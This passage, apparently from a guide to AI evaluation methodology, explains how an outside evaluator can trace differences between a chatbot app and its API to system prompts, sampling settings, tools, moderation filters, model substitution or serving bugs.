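Suppose the evaluator finds that the app refuses her prompts in 60% of runs and the API in 25%, a gap far larger than noise can explain. She knows that the two deployed systems behave differently, but not why. The cause could be a stricter system prompt in the app, a filter that blocks some answers, or a different model under the same name.

Wang and colleagues divide the path from prompt to answer into nine layers. The table adapts their list and shows what an outsider can do about each.

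| Layer | What it includes | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input handling | How the text reaches the model | Hold fixed, by entering the same plain text |
| 2. Account and routing | Subscription, hidden experiments, choice of server | Hold the subscription fixed and vary the account, but not control hidden routing |
| 3. User context | Memory, custom instructions, earlier messages | Hold fixed or vary |
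| 4. Provider instructions | The app's system prompt | Neither in the app, but imitate them through the API |
| 5. Sampling and reasoning | Temperature, reasoning effort | Vary through the API where the provider allows it; in the app, choose only between the modes on offer |
| 6. Serving | Batching, caching, hardware | Neither |
| 7. Model weights | The exact version of the model | Neither, beyond choosing a label |
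| 8. Tools | Web search and similar functions | Usually hold fixed or vary |
| 9. Output processing | Formatting, filters | Remove the formatting, but not filters that act before the answer appears |

The evaluator should already have matched the layers she can hold fixed. Of the remaining layers, she can experiment mainly with layers 4 and 5, and mostly on the API side.

### Changing one API setting at a time

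She cannot take the system prompt out of the app, but she can add one to the API and see whether the API then behaves more like the app. To do this, she reruns the unchanged API, runs the same prompts with one setting changed, and compares the two sets of API runs. Let $a$ be the API's average outcome, $a'$ its average with the new setting, and $b$ the app's average. The share of the gap that the setting closes is

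$$\frac{a' - a}{b - a}$$

If a candidate system prompt raises the API's refusal rate from 25% to 50%, it closes 25 points of the 35-point gap between the API and the app, or 71%. A share of 100% means the API now matches the app on average. A negative share means the API has moved further from the app, and a share above 100% means it has overshot.

The movement also has to exceed the API's own noise. With 100 prompts, five runs of each and a run variance of 0.15 at both settings, the standard error of $a' - a$ is $\sqrt{0.30/500}$, or 2.4 points. A movement of 25 points is well beyond that, but one of 3 points could easily be chance.

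She should use half of the baseline runs to calculate the gap and the other half to calculate the movement. If she uses the same runs for both parts of the fraction and their refusal rate happens to be 3 percentage points too low, both the gap and the movement will look 3 points too large, so a setting with no effect will seem to close part of the gap.

Even a perfect match shows only that the setting *could* cause the difference. Several settings may raise the refusal rate to 60%, so she should check whether the API with the setting she found also matches the app on new prompts. Testing settings one at a time can also miss a difference that two of them cause together. For example, a system prompt may have an effect only when the model reasons at length.

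### What published system prompts change

Wang and colleagues ran this experiment with publicly circulating system prompts that supposedly came from the apps. They had prompts for five of their seven systems, which gave 45 combinations of system and benchmark.

The prompts lowered the API's test-retest agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the app's 94.8%, and the remaining difference was not significant (p = 0.413). That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.7 to 1.7 points for the remaining difference, so the prompts may have closed all of the gap in repeatability or only about a third of it. Agreement tends to fall when accuracy falls, so the drop in agreement is not separate evidence that the prompts are authentic.

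Wang and colleagues report that the average absolute gap in accuracy between the API and the app hardly changed with the prompts, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Averaging the results for the 45 combinations instead gives 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them. Wang and colleagues may have averaged over individual prompts. Either way, the prompts did not make the API a better stand-in for the app on a typical benchmark.

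However, averaging absolute gaps hides a large shift. The prompts lowered the API's accuracy in 38 of the 45 combinations. Without them, the API was on average 3.4 points more accurate than the app, but with them it was only 0.5 points more accurate. The prompts therefore removed most of the average gap, but they did so partly by pushing the API below the app on some benchmarks. These examples show how uneven the effect was:

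| System and benchmark | API | API with published prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, WinoGrande | 97.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, HellaSwag | 96.4% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, AITA | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0% | 92.6% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, AITA | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AITA | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
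| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |

In the top three rows, the published prompt could explain nearly all of the difference. In the fourth, it closes only 7% of the largest gap outside AITA. In the last row, the prompt lowered GPT 5.3 Instant's HellaSwag score by 25 points, yet the app scored slightly higher than the plain API. If the app used the same text with the same model, its score should have dropped by a similar amount. Either the published text differs from the app's real instructions, or something else in the app cancels its effect.

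Excluding this single combination also cuts the API's average lead from 3.6 points to 1.1, but the average absolute gap falls only from 3.9 to 3.6.

A gap that remains after matching the available settings could still come from the system prompt, because the evaluator may have used the wrong one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may be out of date or incomplete, yet they reason that such a gap must come from components outside researchers' control. The experiment shows that instructions of this kind can change accuracy by as much as the channel does, but not how much of the gap the real instructions cause. An evaluator who has several dated versions of a published prompt can test them all, and if the results differ greatly, she should not rely on any one version.

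### Sampling and reasoning settings

Wang and colleagues also varied the sampling settings of four models on two benchmarks, BBQ and HellaSwag. They tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.7, and two values of top-p, a setting that restricts the random draw to the most likely tokens. They ran each setting three times. None of the eight combinations of model and benchmark showed a significant change in accuracy, and the largest difference between any two settings was 1.6 points.

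Three runs per setting are too few to rule out small effects. On HellaSwag, the accuracy of runs at the same setting had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the 95% interval for the difference between two settings is about ±2.2 points. The average gap between the API and the app in these eight combinations was 2.4 points. Temperature is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 4 or 5 points, but it could account for much of a typical one. On BBQ, the interval is narrower, about ±1.3 points.

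Another limitation is that the experiment tested no temperature above 0.7. The app could be using a higher one, since it was less repeatable than the API. The experiment also left out WinoGrande and AITA, the benchmarks with the largest gaps.

Klem and Peters found some further evidence that temperature is not the main cause. For three models, changing the API from its default setting to temperature 0 did not affect whether any of the 12 differences from the app was statistically significant. Only one difference changed direction, and it was small at both settings.

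Wang and colleagues compared low, medium and high reasoning effort, again with three runs each. Accuracy changed significantly in one of eight combinations, GPT 5.4 on HellaSwag, where it rose from 92.1% to 94.4% with more effort. Claude Sonnet's accuracy varied more on the same benchmark, by 4.2 points, but its runs were too inconsistent for the difference to be significant (p = 0.106).

Whether a model reasons at all matters more than how much. The sampling experiments had reasoning switched off, so they can serve as a comparison:

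| Model and benchmark | API, reasoning off | API, reasoning on | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, HellaSwag | 85.5% to 87.1% | 92.1% to 94.4% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HellaSwag | 91.6% to 92.3% | 87.5% to 88.9% | 89.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBQ | 87.7% to 88.7% | 91.6% to 92.3% | 84.0% |

A proposed cause has to fit the results on all the benchmarks. Turning reasoning on for Claude Haiku in the API brings its results close to the app's on HellaSwag but moves them further away on BBQ, so the difference can't be explained just by supposing that the app runs the model with reasoning on.

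Scarso and colleagues collected ratings from Grok in February. Even with reasoning on, the API rated the pseudo-scientific claim 48.8, far above the website's average of 5.5, so reasoning cannot explain the website's low rating. Only the website's rating had fallen since November, so the cause is probably a change to the website alone.

The direction of the difference varied among the other models tested. On the same claim, GPT-4.1's rating was 22 points lower on the web than through the API, while Gemini 3 Pro's was 21 points higher. General explanations such as "apps are more cautious" therefore need evidence from the particular model and task.

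### Tools that only look the same

The API and the app may use different tools even when the same type of tool is switched on in both. In their study of health questions, Pu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 web search through the API, set it to retrieve a large amount of context, and let the model decide when to search. ChatGPT may use a different search service or follow different instructions about when to search. The API's system prompt was also empty, so the difference in cited sources could come from the search tool, the instructions or both.

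If search can be switched off in the app, the evaluator can measure the excess difference with and without it. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared the wording of API and app answers to BBQ questions in this way. With search on, the average Jaccard similarity fell to 0.35 within each channel and rose to 0.26 across channels. Search therefore made the answers less repeatable but reduced the excess difference between channels to about 0.09. A tool that adds a lot of noise is not necessarily the cause of the excess difference.

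### Moderation and filters

If the channels differ in how often they refuse, a filter outside the model is an obvious possible cause. AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation*, a study of chatbots and elections, found that Google had put electoral safeguards on the web version of Gemini but not on its API. It also found that Microsoft's Copilot blocked 90% of prompts about the European elections in English but only 28% in German. Because safeguards can vary this much by language, an evaluator can test for them by translating her prompts. If the gap between channels nearly disappears in another language while the API's refusal rate stays the same, a filter or an instruction is a more likely cause than a different model. She can also compare the wording of the refusals, because a filter often repeats one stock sentence, whereas a model usually varies its wording.

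Lipphardt and colleagues made the most direct comparison of moderation on the two channels. During one week in October 2025, they submitted 100 sensitive statements and questions, on topics such as religion, politics and hate speech, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They ran each prompt once per model and channel, for 400 answers. They automated the API runs, but the websites blocked automation, so a researcher entered those prompts by hand.

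Different judges then decided which answer in each of the 100 pairs was more heavily moderated. The table shows how many web answers and how many API answers each judge chose. The remaining pairs were ties.

| Judge | Gemini: web / API | ChatGPT: web / API |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers, judging together | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

The evidence for stricter moderation on the web depends heavily on the judge. Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently stricter because all six splits point that way. But by the sign test, a split at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 would occur by chance 12% of the time, and the other GPT-4o split and both human splits are even weaker evidence. Only Claude's judgments show a clear difference, and for ChatGPT they matched the researchers' judgments in just 14% of cases.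 A separate classifier, which scored each answer on its own, marked far more of ChatGPT's web answers than its API answers as moderated (86% against 26%), but found the reverse for Gemini (78% against 89%).

The study also used only one run per statement, so it has no measure of run-to-run noise. A pair may differ by chance even if the websites treat that statement the same way.

The differences in length are much clearer. Gemini's answers averaged 2,333 characters through the API and 1,746 on the web, while ChatGPT's averaged 1,389 through the API and 2,752 on the web. Lipphardt and colleagues take these opposite directions as a sign that the channels use different generation settings, not just filters applied afterwards, but different system prompts would explain them equally well.

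Part of the difference may also come from how the experiment was set up. The researchers told the models, "You are an expert at responding to statements." They put this sentence in the system prompt in the API but had to put it in the user's message on the web, and models may give the two positions different weight. Running the API again with the sentence in the user's message would show how much its position matters, and each repeat would take only 100 more automated requests per model.

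### Testing whether the channels serve the same model

All the explanations so far assume that the app and the API use the same model. Wang and colleagues call their inability to confirm this a central limitation. An app could also switch models for only some requests. If it sends a share $\rho$ of them to a substitute, its expected accuracy is

$$b = (1-\rho)A + \rho B$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the advertised model and $B$ that of the substitute. The evaluator can measure both through the API and then solve for $\rho$.

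For example, the app might sometimes answer "GPT 5.4 Thinking" requests without reasoning. Wang and colleagues ran GPT 5.4 without reasoning through the API, which makes it possible to test this idea:

| Benchmark | API, with reasoning | API, without reasoning | App | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 94.6% | 81.7% | 94.0% | 5% |
| MMLU | 95.7% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 74% |
| AITA | 84.8% | 82.0% | 75.6% | Impossible |
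| WinoGrande | 94.0% | 85.4% | 75.0% | Impossible |

Skipped reasoning cannot fully explain the difference. On AITA and WinoGrande, the app did worse than both versions, so no mixture of the two can explain its scores. The other two benchmarks would require very different mixtures, although routing could have changed between collection dates. The published system prompt could account for the AITA result, but it had little effect on WinoGrande, where a weaker third model is still a possible explanation.

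Researchers have also developed general tests of whether an endpoint serves the advertised model. The test by Gao and colleagues, described earlier, compares text from the endpoint with text from a trusted copy. In simulations, it detected about three-quarters of substitutions between closely related Llama models and all other substitutions. To avoid flagging a harmless difference in number format, the researchers compared each commercial endpoint with two copies of Meta's model, one in full precision and one in a 16-bit format, and flagged the endpoint only if it differed from both.

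Later methods examine token probabilities more closely. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares one answer from the endpoint for each prompt with many answers from a local copy, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). It scores each answer by how highly the local model ranks its tokens, then finds where the endpoint's score falls among the local scores. If both sources have the same distribution, these positions should be spread evenly over many prompts. The test needs token probabilities from a reference model, which outsiders do not have for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The method of Gao and colleagues needs only text, so it is the one she could apply to an app.

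But hidden instructions make a positive result hard to interpret. These tests check whether two sources produce the same distribution of answers, and a system prompt changes that distribution even if the model is the same. Added instructions are explicitly listed among the changes the rank-based test can detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to models, warns that changes in system prompts or sampling settings can lead to false accusations of model substitution. A significant difference between ChatGPT and the API would therefore be unsurprising and would not show which model the app used.

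The size of the difference does not show its cause either. On one task, Gao and colleagues found that Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its answers were less varied than the original's, which a different sampling setting could also produce, so the distance does not mean that Perplexity had switched to an unrelated model.

*API-TAIL* (2026) treats "the same model" as a family of possible deployments. An honest provider may choose its own temperature, system prompt and software, so a test that uses only one reference deployment will confuse these choices with substitution. An evaluator could likewise run the API with several plausible system prompts and reasoning settings, and reject the hypothesis of a shared model only if the app differs significantly from every version. This limits false alarms if one of the versions matches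 the app's real configuration. The evaluator cannot know whether one does, so even a rejection would only narrow the possibilities.

Finding no difference would be more informative, provided the test had enough runs to detect a model swap. If the app's answers can't be statistically distinguished from those of one API configuration but clearly differ from those of the provider's other models, the simplest explanation is that both channels use the same model.

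### When the provider confirms a fault

Sometimes the cause is in the serving layer, which outsiders cannot see or change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Providers rarely publish both the cause of such a problem and how often it occurred on different platforms, as Anthropic did here.

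One of the bugs sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed the load sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On the other platforms that offer Claude, the share was much smaller. It never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

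These figures compare platforms, not the Claude app with the API, but they show how the same model can perform differently depending on the route. If a misrouted request were 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, the bug would have lowered average accuracy by 3.2 points in the worst hour, about as much as the overall gap between API and app that Wang and colleagues measured. At the initial rate of 0.8%, the loss would have been 0.16 points, which would take a very large sample to detect.

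The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. One evaluator could have received bad answers throughout a 20-turn conversation while another saw nothing unusual. A fault like this produces the shared errors that make whole runs shift together.

Another bug affected only Anthropic's own API servers that used one type of hardware. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. These characters are easier to trace than a small drop in accuracy, because neither a system prompt nor ordinary sampling is likely to cause them. It is therefore worth reading a sample of the answers as well as scoring them.

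The third bug, in the software that selects likely tokens, sometimes removed the most probable token, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic says its own evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, and that the mixture of symptoms looked like random deterioration. Engineers with full access took weeks to separate the three overlapping faults, so an outsider is unlikely to identify one from accuracy scores alone.

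She can still look at how the gap changes over time. A gap that appears suddenly on one channel, affects unrelated tasks and disappears a week later suggests a temporary fault, though an update that the provider later withdrew would look the same. To tell them apart, she needs to record the exact time, account and displayed model name for every run and compare her results with any explanation the provider later publishes.
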